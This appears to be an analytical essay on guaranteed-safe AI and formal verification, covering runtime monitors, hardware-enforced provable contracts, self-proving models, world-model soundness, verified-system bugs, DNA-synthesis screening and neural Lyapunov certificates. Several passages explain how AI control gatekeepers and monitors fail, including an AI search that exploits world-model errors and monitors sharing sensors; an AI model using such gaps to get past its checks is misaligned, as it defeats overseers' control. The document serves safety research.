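Proving that a backup controller is safe can be difficult too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for this proof in cyber-physical systems (CPS), such as robots and aircraft. Its monitor always stores a plan, a list of commands it has already checked. At every step, the main controller proposes a command and the backup controller extends it into a complete plan. The monitor checks whether the new plan would keep the system safe forever, assuming that the system repeats the last command once the list runs out. If so, the new plan replaces the stored one. If not, or if the check takes too long, the monitor carries out the next command from the stored plan.

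Mehmood and colleagues prove that this is safe whatever the two controllers do. The stored plan is safe at the start, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, so by induction there is always a safe plan to follow. A finite plan can guarantee safety forever because it ends with something the system can safely keep doing. A driverless car's plan might end with the car parked at the side of the road, and a plan for a group of aircraft might end with them flying in circles that never cross.

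No stored plan, meaning a fixed list of pump settings, can keep the tank safe forever. For example, if the pump adds 1 every minute, the level can still drift by 0.5 a minute in either direction, so a tank that starts at 5 could overflow in 11 minutes. The tank's backup therefore has to be a rule that chooses the pump setting based on the current level, and somebody has to verify that rule.

Safety requires only a correct monitor, but a monitor that rejected every new plan would be safe and useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove in a second theorem that the main controller stays in charge throughout if its commands are always recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

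### Aircraft with unreliable networks

Mehmood and colleagues tested their design on simulated F-16 fighter aircraft. The backup controller used neural networks from ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system whose networks Reluplex was built to verify. ACAS Xu was designed for two aircraft, but the simulations used up to 15. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle, flying towards its centre, and the main controller commanded each one to continue to the far side.

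With three aircraft and no monitor, the networks let two aircraft pass within 175 feet of each other, although 500 feet already counts as a near collision. With a monitor that required 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft and no monitor, the networks kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, but only by taking long detours. The monitor let them come as close as 1,600 feet and so interfered less with their routes. In the largest test, 15 aircraft came no closer than 1,500.5 feet and fell into a pattern like traffic on a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

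Verifiers have proved properties of individual ACAS Xu networks, such as never advising "clear of conflict" in certain encounters. Mehmood and colleagues point out that such proofs don't imply that aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, which also depends on how the aircraft move. For example, the designers of ACAS Xu intended its advice to produce a turn at a fixed rate, but an F-16 has to roll before it turns. The monitor checked the aircraft's movements and needed no proof about the networks.

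To handle that many aircraft, the monitor used a weaker world model. It simulated a single future for each plan, with no wind and no sensor errors. A gust would eliminate the margin of half a foot in 1,500. In another test, with seven robots on a flat surface, Mehmood and colleagues allowed for errors in position and speed, and the monitor took about two milliseconds to calculate every place each robot might reach. It used zonotopes, the same shapes that some verifiers use for neural networks. Such calculations are much harder for the 15 aircraft, because their motion is nonlinear and takes 240 numbers to describe, compared with 28 for the robots' linear motion.

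The simulation must also be fast enough for the monitor to approve a plan in time. On a laptop, it ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. The monitor would use its stored plan whenever it ran out of time, so a slow simulation would make it more restrictive but not unsafe.

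### Putting the check into hardware

A gatekeeper that runs as ordinary software offers little protection against a system that can break into computers. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to build the check into the machines that do dangerous things, such as DNA synthesisers, drones and the chips that run AI. Secure hardware would check that an action complies with a formal specification before the device could carry it out. They call a rule enforced this way a "provable contract". A "meta-contract" sets how people may change the rules, for instance by a vote.

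Tegmark and Omohundro also want these machines to refuse any program that doesn't come with a proof about its behaviour. George Necula proposed such "proof-carrying code" in the 1990s, for much simpler properties. Requiring a proof is stricter than having the gatekeeper check each action, because the proof must cover everything the program might ever do, though the machine has to check it only once. A network whose weights nobody can reason about could not come with such a proof, so Tegmark and Omohundro expect that these programs will generally not be neural networks.

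Whether the machine checks whole programs or single actions, it needs a proof checker that people can trust. Tegmark and Omohundro's example is the checker for the proof language Metamath. It consists of 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the length of the proof. An AI system may write the program and the proof but not the checker. People then need to understand only the specification and those 300 lines.

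Several of the uses they suggest need hardly any world model. A chip could stop working after a certain date, outside a certain area, or when a regulator stops sending it the digital tokens it needs to run. These specifications concern permission rather than consequences, so they are easy to state exactly. In his reply to Hatfield-Dodds, Omohundro described a DNA synthesiser that would make only sequences on a biosafety board's list. The board, not the machine, would make the difficult judgement of which sequences are harmful, and the proof would cover only whether the machine keeps to the list.

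The hardware is the least developed part of the proposal. An attacker may cut a chip open, heat it or feed its sensors false readings. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the chip's secret keys, but they concede that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any device, and that a device that disables itself when disturbed is easy to sabotage. Their unsolved problems include proving that a device will detect every physically possible attack and building sensors whose readings are provably valid.

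They also argue that safety requires proof. According to Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This is correct if no proof exists, but a system isn't necessarily unsafe just because nobody has found a proof, since the shortest one may be far too long to write down. Checking every possible state of a finite machine counts as a proof, but even a small memory has far too many states to check.

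### Models that prove their own answers

Some tasks have an exact definition of a correct answer, so a checker does not need a model of the physical world. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train "self-proving models" for such tasks in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. The model answers a question and then has to prove to a fixed checking program, V, that the answer is correct.

The experiment used the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 84 and 30, it is 6. This can be proved by also giving two whole numbers, −1 and 3, because (−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The checker confirms the sum and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A model that answered 3 could not produce a valid proof, since every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple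 of 6. A model that answered 12 would fail because 12 doesn't divide 30.

Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer to give both the answer and the proof. For 96 per cent of inputs, its best version produced a correct answer with a proof that V accepted. For the other 4 per cent, the user gets no verified answer but is not misled.

This guarantee is weaker for the model's success than for V's soundness. Amit and colleagues require the model to succeed with high probability on a random input, so its success rate could be much lower on unusual questions. V must be sound on every input and against every model, including an adversarial one. *Black-Box Simplex* makes the same division, with safety depending only on the monitor and usefulness on the controllers.

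The proof may also be a conversation, which computer scientists call an interactive proof. Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that they are different colours. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and she would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. When V accepts an interactive proof, there is therefore a small chance of error, which more rounds can reduce. Interactive proofs exist even for some statements that may have no short written proof, although producing these proofs may take an enormous amount of computation.

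Someone has to write V, so the method only works for questions whose answers people know how to check. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out this reliance on hand-made verifiers and studies trained verifiers. A trained verifier could judge answers that nobody can write a program to check, but someone would then have to show that no model can fool it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most other work on checking model outputs either uses the checks only for training or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes.

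In a gatekeeper's cycle, a self-proving model could propose an action and a proof, and V could check the proof. V would then need M and φ, because whether a pump setting is "correct" depends on the tank. A failed proof would also be a bigger problem than it is for a calculator, which can return nothing when it can't prove its answer, because the tank needs a pump setting every minute.

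## Is a world model any easier to trust than the weights?

The gatekeeper's proof for the water tank doesn't use the network's weights, but every line of it depends on the world model M. If real demand can exceed M's limit of 1.5, the tank can run dry even though the proof is valid. That is why Hatfield-Dodds said in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that world models only move the problem. He would rather their advocates did threat modelling than argue that a model matches reality. Threat modelling means listing the things that could go wrong and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

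Moving the problem of trust from the weights to a world model is worthwhile if the model is easier to check. The weights of a large model are billions of numbers that nobody can read, whereas the tank's M is one equation and two limits on demand, which a water engineer could compare with meter records. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than any program that plays it well. They add that only experience can show whether the world model or the AI system is easier to make understandable in a given domain.

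Chess is an easy case for a world model because people invented the game and its rules are complete by definition. A network's weights are all in a file, which gives them an advantage over most world models. A model of a water tank, for example, can't list everything that can happen to the tank.

### Proofs about symbols

Dickson put the objection more generally, arguing that a proof applies to symbols and somebody has to show that the symbols correspond to things in the world. The proofs about the Perseverance lander's software, for example, did not cover a short circuit in the computer that ran it. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions to software, and about half of those missions have failed. On these figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50 per cent to about 40.

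Dickson adds that a buyer with a valid proof about a machine's design still has to establish that their machine matches the design, with no manufacturing defects or hidden additions. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't even check which program is answering. He concludes that any such proof would need continuous physical inspections as well.

Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday conditions, which fails only in extreme places such as black holes. Another participant objected that knowing the basic laws doesn't provide a usable model. Nobody could start from quantum field theory and work out how water freezes under pressure. Engineers use approximations fitted to measurements, with different ones for each material and situation.

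Omohundro also pointed out that a proof doesn't require a simulation. His example was a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m and speed v, and the spring has stiffness k and is stretched by x, the total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² stays constant without friction. The stretch can therefore never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight bounces. With 2 joules of energy and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the limit is 20 centimetres. Friction only makes the movement smaller, but the limit fails if somebody pushes the weight or the spring snaps.

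Approximate models can still support reliable engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. But a critic of Omohundro pointed out that bridge design rules work for engineers who want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could obey every rule and exploit a weakness that the rules don't cover. An AI system that searches through millions of designs for the cheapest one could find the same weakness without aiming to cause a collapse.

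### Somebody else's server

A programmer who commented on Dickson's essay gave an example in which physics hardly matters. Programmers can prove that a piece of code never runs two motors in opposite directions, or that no input makes it overflow its memory. Both are properties of the code itself. Suppose instead that the specification forbids the program from damaging anyone else's computer, and the program sends a stranger's database server a sequence of ordinary requests that triggers an undiscovered bug. To rule this out, M would have to include the server's code, including the bug, and the code of every other machine the program might reach.

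Over-approximation fails here for the same reason it fails for code that may contain a zero-day. A sound M would make the gatekeeper block every request. If M instead assumes that servers handle ordinary requests correctly, the program can do its job, but M is unsound because some servers mishandle them.

Omohundro proposes removing the bug instead of modelling it. The server's owner has its code and can prove that it handles every possible sequence of requests correctly. M then needs only the server's specification. But this protects only servers that somebody has rebuilt and verified. Omohundro expects the transition to be very difficult, with older systems open to attack throughout.

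### Bounds and stated assumptions

Ammann replied to Dickson that a world model has to be sound but not exact. This answers Dickson's complaint that nobody can collect complete data about the starting conditions well, since a range for demand requires no data about individual households. But it doesn't explain how to establish that the range is wide enough.

One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. However, she notes that nobody has certified a limit on this approximation's error, so the robot's success is evidence that a simple model can be useful but not that it can be sound. If the approximation is badly wrong on one stroke in a thousand,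 the robot loses a point, but a safety proof that relied on it would be invalid.

Hatfield-Dodds ridiculed the idea that people could build sound models that still permit useful actions. The tank is a counterexample, though a very simple one, while the example of the stranger's server supports his view.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the objection applies to every approach to safety. Testers assume that future inputs will resemble past ones, and people who rely on a threat model assume that its list of threats has no serious gaps. The assumptions in a world model are at least written down, so regulators and outsiders can challenge them. This is an advantage over weights that nobody can read. But people can write down only the assumptions they notice. The engineer who left leaks out of the tank's equation probably never thought "I assume that the tank doesn't leak".

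An unstated assumption may also do more damage in a proof than in a threat model. People who use a threat model usually know it is incomplete and keep other precautions, but they may drop those precautions once they have a proof of safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if one can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because the AI system has to predict the results of one plan, while M has to cover those of every action that the gatekeeper might let through. The system's knowledge of the world may also be in its weights, where nobody can audit it.

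### Where verified systems have failed

Software provides the best evidence about which assumptions fail in practice, because people have verified real programs and others have then looked for bugs in them. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs. Fonseca and colleagues looked for more than eight months and found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols that coordinate the computers. Those protocols are notoriously hard to program, and even mature unverified systems have many bugs in theirs.

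| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | a crash while saving could destroy the only saved copy |
| Specification | 2 | a test could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | a tool could report that an incorrect program was correct |

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code were mistakes about M, the program's surroundings. For example, Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but the connecting code sent messages in a way that could lose or duplicate them. A duplicated message could overwrite a new value with an old one. Verdi crashed when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, because a function generated from verified code ran out of a type of memory that the proof did not cover. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang.

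The specification bugs were subtler. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer recognised repeated requests and might carry out the same one twice. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew their specification allowed this and that their definition of correctness didn't require each request to take effect only once. Users who expected that would have been wrong to rely on the proof for it.

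Both sides can draw on these results. The bugs were in the components to which verification had moved the problem, as Hatfield-Dodds's objection would suggest. But those components typically have only a few hundred lines of code, while the systems have between 20,000 and 54,000 lines each. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for these components that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting code. Three research prototypes are a small sample, though, and networks and disks are easier to describe than most of the world.

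A more recent dispute concerns libcrux, a library of verified cryptographic code. Its developers wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software (2026) responded by reporting three bugs, two in the mathematical specification of an encryption method and one in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete. This is one party's account, but the specification errors would be particularly serious because a program can satisfy a specification that is wrong.

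Sometimes the mistake is in the model of the hardware. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, gives the example of "rowhammer". According to the circuit diagram, a program that writes only to memory cells 1 and 3 cannot change cell 2. In a real chip, writing to cells 1 and 3 rapidly enough can cause electrical interference that changes the contents of cell 2. An attacker could therefore alter cell 2 even if a valid proof based on the diagram showed that it was protected.

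Omohundro sees rowhammer as a reason for more formal methods. He would model the electrical effect, work out which memory access patterns cause it, and rewrite programs to avoid those patterns. This could protect against rowhammer, but only because the effect is already known. Before it was discovered, the people writing the model had no reason to include it.

A world model tends to be easier to trust than weights when it describes things that people designed and can test separately, such as a disk or a pump. Even then, it covers only the failures that somebody has thought of.

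### A leak in the tank

Suppose the tank cracks and leaks 0.4 a minute. Households still draw between 0.5 and 1.5, so the total outflow can reach 1.9. Every line of the proof is correct, but M doesn't include the leak. At a level of 0.2, the gatekeeper lets the network pump as little as 1.3, because 0.2 + 1.3 − 1.5 = 0. If the outflow is 1.9, the tank runs dry and households are left 0.4 short.

Ammann and Dalrymple and colleagues propose to deal with such errors by adding a runtime monitor, a program that watches whether observations still fit the world model and triggers a fallback when they do not. For the tank, the monitor can calculate each minute's outflow from the levels before and after:

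d = x + u − x′.

If the level falls from 6 to 5.2 while the pump adds 1, the outflow is 1.8. This is more than M allows, so the monitor raises an alarm and hands control to the backup.

At night, when households draw only 0.6, the total outflow is 1.0 and the monitor doesn't detect the leak. The missed leak is harmless because the proof depends only on the total outflow, which is still within the assumed range. The danger is in the first minute that the outflow exceeds 1.5, because the monitor can measure the water only after it has left the tank. If the level was 0.2, the tank may already be dry when the alarm sounds.

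The gatekeeper could prevent this by always keeping 0.4 in reserve, but it would then have to pump at least 1.9 − x, just as it would if M allowed outflows of up to 1.9. A monitor therefore can't replace a wider model when a single surprise can cause harm.

Monitors are more useful when harm takes time to develop. Suppose the leak is 0.8 a minute, so the outflow can reach 2.3. The pump can supply at most 2, so no pump setting can guarantee that the tank won't run dry. But if the alarm sounds when the level is 5, running the pump at its maximum gives an engineer at least 16 minutes to close a valve.

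Hatfield-Dodds thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. He is right that the need for a monitor shows the guarantee is conditional. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, since they define their guarantees relative to a world model. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends making the conditions part of the design, so that the system checks while it runs that its observations are recent, that the model still applies and that a backup action is available. Such checks make a conditional guarantee more useful, although the name "guaranteed safe AI" does little to make the conditions clear.

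A monitor can also fail at the same time as the thing it monitors. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that monitors, planners and recovery systems may share sensors or clocks. Suppose the tank's only gauge sticks at 5 while the network pumps in 1 every minute. The monitor calculates an outflow of 5 + 1 − 5 = 1, which looks normal. If households are actually drawing 1.5 a minute, a tank that started at 5 will be empty in ten minutes, and the monitor will not raise an alarm.

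A second gauge helps if the two fail independently. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, the chance that both fail that day is one in a million. But if they share a power supply that fails on one day in 10,000, the chance of losing both is about a hundred times higher. That the gauges fail independently is therefore another assumption about the world that somebody has to check.

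Some researchers want the system to correct its model as it runs. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a method that uses observations to estimate how wrong a learned world model's predictions are, and adjusts the system's estimate of how safe it is. For the tank, this would be like raising the upper limit on outflow after measuring 1.8. This should make overconfidence less common, but the next error could still exceed an estimate based on past ones, for example if a crack widens. Monitoring water levels also doesn't reveal a problem with something that M omits altogether, such as contamination.

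### How small errors in the model add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how doubts about the world model weaken a guarantee. Suppose someone has proved that a system is safe for n steps according to M, and that M is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then

P(the system is safe for n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)^n.

The reasoning is that the system is safe whenever M is right at every step. M is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, at both of the first two steps with probability at least (1 − ε)², and so on. The table below shows the result for a system that makes one decision a second.

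| Steps | Time | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.000001 | ε = 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 0.905 | 0.999 | 0.99999 |
| 86,400 | 1 day | 0.0002 | 0.917 | 0.999 |
| 31,536,000 | 1 year | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.73 |

If a model has a 99.99 per cent chance of being right at each one-second step, the guaranteed probability of safety drops to a half in less than two hours. To guarantee 99.9 per cent for a whole day, the chance of an error at each step must be no more than about one in 86 million.

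The multiplication is valid only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that M has been right at all previous steps. This holds if the errors are independent. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, and the errors may be related in any way, the guaranteed probability over n steps is 1 − nε. That is 0.9 at 1,000 steps, but it is below zero at 86,400 steps, so there is no guarantee.

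The real probability of safety may be much higher than these limits. Suppose one tank in 10,000 leaves the factory with a leak and the others never leak. If leaks are the only possible error, M is right for the whole year with probability 0.9999, because the errors all occur in the same few tanks. An error may also do no harm. For example, a leak of 0.4 that lasts a minute hardly matters when the tank is half full.

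But the formula is too optimistic if the AI system's choices affect how often M is wrong. Suppose M is wrong about one action in 10,000. A system that chooses at random will pick that action with probability 0.0001. If M's error makes the action look especially attractive, a system that searches for the best action may choose it at the first step, and ε would then be close to 1.

Someone also has to estimate ε, usually by testing. If N observations show no errors, the usual 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/N. Supporting an ε of one in 100 million therefore takes about 300 million observations without an error, or nine and a half years at one a second. A thousand similar tanks could provide them in three and a half days. As with driverless cars, the result holds only while conditions stay the same.

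Using a world model therefore still requires some of the testing it was meant to replace. But engineers test the tank rather than the network, so they don't have to repeat the tests for each new network, provided that it is no better than the last one at finding the model's mistakes.

### DNA synthesis

Monitors are of little use when the first mistake could be catastrophic, as with a machine that makes DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro discussed a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, in which terrorists use AI to design a deadly virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that provably safe infrastructure could stop such an attack at every stage. For example, AI that designs biological molecules would make only designs that were "provably safe for humans", and DNA synthesis machines would not run without a proof of safety.

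Hatfield-Dodds understood this as a demand to prove that each DNA sequence is harmless to people, which he said would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He pointed out that biologists still don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Dickson interpreted the proposal in the same way, and thought that the world model would have to simulate a whole human body for years to predict a virus's effects precisely. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell with two billion atoms.

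Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had proposed only a machine that follows a biosafety board's list, not an automatic test of which sequences are safe. Their proposal requires a model of the machine and of possible attacks on it, but not of the human body.

The clarification makes the proposal much more plausible, but the critics had reason to read it their way, because the original paper did require designs to be provably safe for humans. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, also describe a more ambitious system. It would use a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify that the risk of harmful applications of a given sequence stays below a set limit.

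If the proof relies on a list of permitted sequences, it doesn't cover the board's mistakes. The list could also slow research down, because scientists who wanted to make something new would have to wait for approval. A stretch of DNA only 200 letters long has 4^200 (about 10^120) possible sequences, so the board could assess only a tiny fraction of them.

Ammann defended a version that does include biology. She argued that we could show a virus can't infect people by pairing every protein its genes encode with every protein on the surface of human cells, and modelling whether each pair could let the virus in. Each calculation would cover only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres, rather than a whole body. If no pair allowed entry, the virus would be harmless. The test would wrongly reject some useful sequences, such as certain gene therapies, but that is acceptable in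 an over-approximation.

The test is sound only if it rejects every sequence that could harm people, and the version Ammann describes probably wouldn't reject them all. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the surface of cells, which a test that compares proteins only with other proteins could miss. HIV normally needs two different human proteins to enter a cell, so a test that checked whether any single pair of viral and human proteins was sufficient for entry would pass it. Some DNA encodes toxins rather than viruses, and Dickson mentions that people could also cause harm by inserting a sequence directly into a human cell's DNA.

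Viruses also mutate, and a proof that a virus can't enter human cells doesn't cover any of its variants. A virus with 30,000 letters of genetic code has 90,000 variants that differ by one letter and about 4 billion that differ by two.

Biologists could extend the test to cover sugars, combinations of proteins, toxins and nearby variants. Each extension would make it safer but also reject more useful sequences. Ammann recognises that screening for binding to human cells already rejects many valuable drugs. She therefore suggests a further stage, in which researchers would develop antibodies against each potentially dangerous protein, and machines would refuse to make a protein only if no antibody worked against it. Clinics could produce the antibodies when needed, and a monitoring network would look for the proteins in the environment. She offers this as an illustration and says it is beyond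 present capabilities.

With that addition, the guarantee becomes that people could detect and treat anything dangerous the machine makes before it causes great harm, rather than that the machine never makes anything dangerous. A world model for that claim would have to cover how quickly a disease spreads, how soon the monitoring network finds it, and whether clinics can produce enough of the antibody in time.

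## Do small learned parts inside the world model weaken the guarantee?

When Hatfield-Dodds called model weights intractable, Ammann replied that this was not a central objection to guaranteed safe AI. Her reply can be set out as an argument:

1. The guarantee concerns the formal world model, so the weights of the large AI system play no part in the proof.
2. The world model may contain neural networks, but only small ones, nowhere near the size of the models that people in AI safety worry about.
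3. Somebody can prove whatever the guarantee requires about networks of that size.
4. The intractability of large models' weights is therefore not a central problem.

Ammann doesn't state line 3, but the argument fails without it. Networks "nowhere near the size of a frontier model" include GPT-2, which verifiers still can't handle as a whole, and the competition's traffic-sign networks, whose properties no tool could prove. A network inside a world model therefore has to be small enough for a verifier, which is a much stricter limit.

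There must also be a precise statement for the verifier to prove, and that depends on the network's job.

| What the network does | What somebody has to prove | Is it enough that the network is small? |
|---|---|---|
| Serves as a certificate, a function whose properties imply safety | The properties hold at every state in the world model | Usually, if the world model has few variables |
| Controls the system | Its actions keep the system safe from every permitted starting point | Sometimes, if the world model has few variables |
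| Predicts part of the world, such as a pump's output | The prediction is never wrong by more than a stated amount | No, the proof also needs facts about the pump |
| Recognises something in the specification, such as a pedestrian | It recognises every pedestrian | No, because nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian |

### Certificates that a solver can check

Suppose that demand on the water tank is a steady 1 a minute, and that a controller pumps u = 1 + (5 − x)/2 whenever the level x is between 3 and 7. A minute later the level is x′ = x + u − 1 = (x + 5)/2. To prove that the level settles at 5, take the function V(x) = (x − 5)², which is zero at 5 and positive everywhere else. Then

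V(x′) = ((x + 5)/2 − 5)² = V(x)/4.

V falls to a quarter of its value every minute, so the level approaches 5. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function. It lets them prove something about the whole future from a calculation about a single step.

For more complicated systems, people often can't guess a suitable V. A neural certificate is a neural network trained to serve as V. In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) used two programs that take turns. A learner adjusts the network until it meets the conditions for a Lyapunov function at a set of sample points. An SMT solver then searches the whole region for a point where the network violates them. If the solver finds one, the learner adds it and 20 random nearby points to the samples and retrains the network. If the solver proves that no such point exists, the certificate is valid. For one system with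 two variables, the solver proved a network with two hidden units valid in the third round.

Ammann's argument is strongest for learned certificates, because nobody has to trust how they were trained. A badly trained certificate fails the check, which leaves people without a proof but never makes an unstable system look stable. The check uses only the certificate's weights and the world model's equations, both of which are written down, so the network adds no new assumption about the world.

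The equations still have to be right. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes certificates that are trained on samples of a model's behaviour and then checked using "full knowledge of the models". If the tank's equation leaves out a leak, a valid certificate proves only that a tank without a leak would be stable.

The networks in these experiments are tiny, but the solver still doesn't always finish. Abate and colleagues tried 11 network sizes on a two-variable system, over circular regions of increasing radius. A single layer of 200 units took 11 seconds for a radius of 10 and about six minutes for a radius of 500. Every network with two layers ran out of time at a radius of 200, including one with seven hidden units. But a single layer of two units also failed at a radius of 500, while a single layer of 50 took 12 seconds. A network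 can be too small to represent any valid certificate, so making it smaller doesn't always make the proof easier.

*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024), partly funded by ARIA, applied the idea to digital circuits. One example is a buffer that repeatedly fills up with seven packets and then empties completely. The property to prove is that the buffer will always become full again. A suitable certificate has the value 14 just after the buffer was full and falls by 1 with every tick of the clock. The value can't fall forever, so the buffer must eventually fill up again.

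Their certificates had hidden layers of eight and five units. With five hours for each task, the method proved 180 of 194 properties of standard circuit designs, compared with 156 for the best commercial tool and 117 and 57 for two leading academic tools. It failed on all ten tasks for one design because training got stuck. Giacobbe and colleagues converted each trained network to whole-number arithmetic before checking it, so the solver checked the exact function used as the certificate, and Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about rounding doesn't apply to these proofs.

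In *Safeguarded AI*, her May 2026 programme thesis for ARIA, Ammann calls neural certificates promising because they are far easier to check than to find. In the circuit experiments, however, finding a certificate by training took less time than checking it on 97 per cent of the tasks, and training often took less than a minute. The comparison with the other tools suggests that checking a certificate can still be much faster than proving the property without one. But the time needed for checking limits how large a certificate can be, and faster training won't raise that limit.

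The checker, an SMT solver, is also a far larger program than the 300-line proof checker that Tegmark and Omohundro describe, and the verification competition showed that large verifiers have bugs. The thesis mentions formats in which a solver can record its reasoning for another program to check. If a small program checked that record, people would have to trust only that program and the translation of the network and the equations into logic.

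### Networks that control a system

A gatekeeper that checks each action doesn't need to know how a controller chose it. ARIA's programme also aims for proofs made in advance, and its thesis explicitly includes systems with neural controllers. Ammann gives the example of a network that controls a power grid. She writes that proving directly that the network keeps the grid stable may be intractable, and proposes a neural certificate instead.

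The certificate does not remove the controller's weights from the proof. Let f be the equation that gives the next state, and N(x; θ) the action that a controller with weights θ takes in state x. The solver then has to prove that

V(f(x, N(x; θ))) < V(x)

at every state x in the region except the target. It therefore has to reason about two networks and the equations of motion together. This is network verification of the kind that Ammann's reply set aside for large models, applied to networks small enough for it.

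The other way to verify a controller is to calculate every state the system could reach, one step at a time. The tank shows why this is difficult. If the level starts between 4 and 6, the controller above pumps between 0.5 and 1.5. A verifier that tracks only ranges combines the lowest level with the lowest inflow and calculates that the next level could be as low as 4 + 0.5 − 1 = 3.5 and, by the same method, as high as 6.5. But the controller pumps most when the level is lowest, so the next level is actually between 4.5 and 5.5. After two steps the calculated range is 2.75 to 7.25, while the real range has shrunk to between 4.75 and 5.25.

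Zonotopes track how level and inflow are related, and would be exact here. With a ReLU controller or more complicated motion, they become loose too, and the looseness accumulates with each step. A Lyapunov function avoids this accumulation because its condition is checked over only one step.

The ACAS Xu networks show that verifying a controller together with its surroundings can give a different result from verifying it alone. The proofs from Reluplex and its successors cover the advice a network gives at a single moment. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran studied what happens when an aircraft follows that advice over a whole encounter. They worked backwards from collisions to look for starting positions that could lead to them. They found encounters in which the aircraft collide, even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every instruction instantly, and another aircraft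 that flies in a straight line.

The small size of these networks helped researchers find the flaw, but neither their size nor the proofs about single moments made the advice safe.

Real systems also face random disturbances, such as gusts of wind. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees (2022)* introduced a certificate for controllers that must reach a target without entering an unsafe region. The certificate V is never negative. It is at most 1 at the start and at least some number λ in the unsafe region, and until the system reaches the target, V falls on average by at least a fixed amount at each step. V behaves like a gambler's money in an unfavourable game. A gambler who starts with £1 has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding £10. Likewise, the system has at most a 1/λ chance of entering the unsafe region, and otherwise it reaches the target.

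Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) improved this bound in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*. With λ = 100 and typical values from their experiment, the guaranteed probability of success rises from 99 to about 99.87 per cent. They then trained networks to steer a point through nine rooms on a flat floor, with random nudges at every step. They could prove nothing about a single network trained for the whole journey, so they divided the journey into legs, each with its own network and certificate, and allowed four hours for each leg.

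The best route had three legs, with guarantees of 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 per cent, which multiply to only about 33 per cent for the whole journey. None of the simulated journeys in the paper's illustration touched a wall, so the real probability of success is probably much higher. But a guarantee of 33 per cent is too weak to use as evidence of safety, even though the problem had only two variables and known equations.

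The number of variables may limit verification more than the number of weights does. The verifier that Žikelić and colleagues used checks points on a grid and uses bounds on how fast each function can change to cover the gaps between them. With 100 points along each axis, a problem with two variables needs 10,000 points, and one with six variables needs a trillion. A power grid has thousands of variables. Methods that don't check a grid of points can do better, but a small network in a complicated world model can still be too hard to verify.

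### A pump that the model has to learn

A certificate or a controller is part of the design, so a solver can check it against the world model, but when a network is part of the world model itself, somebody has to check it against the real world.

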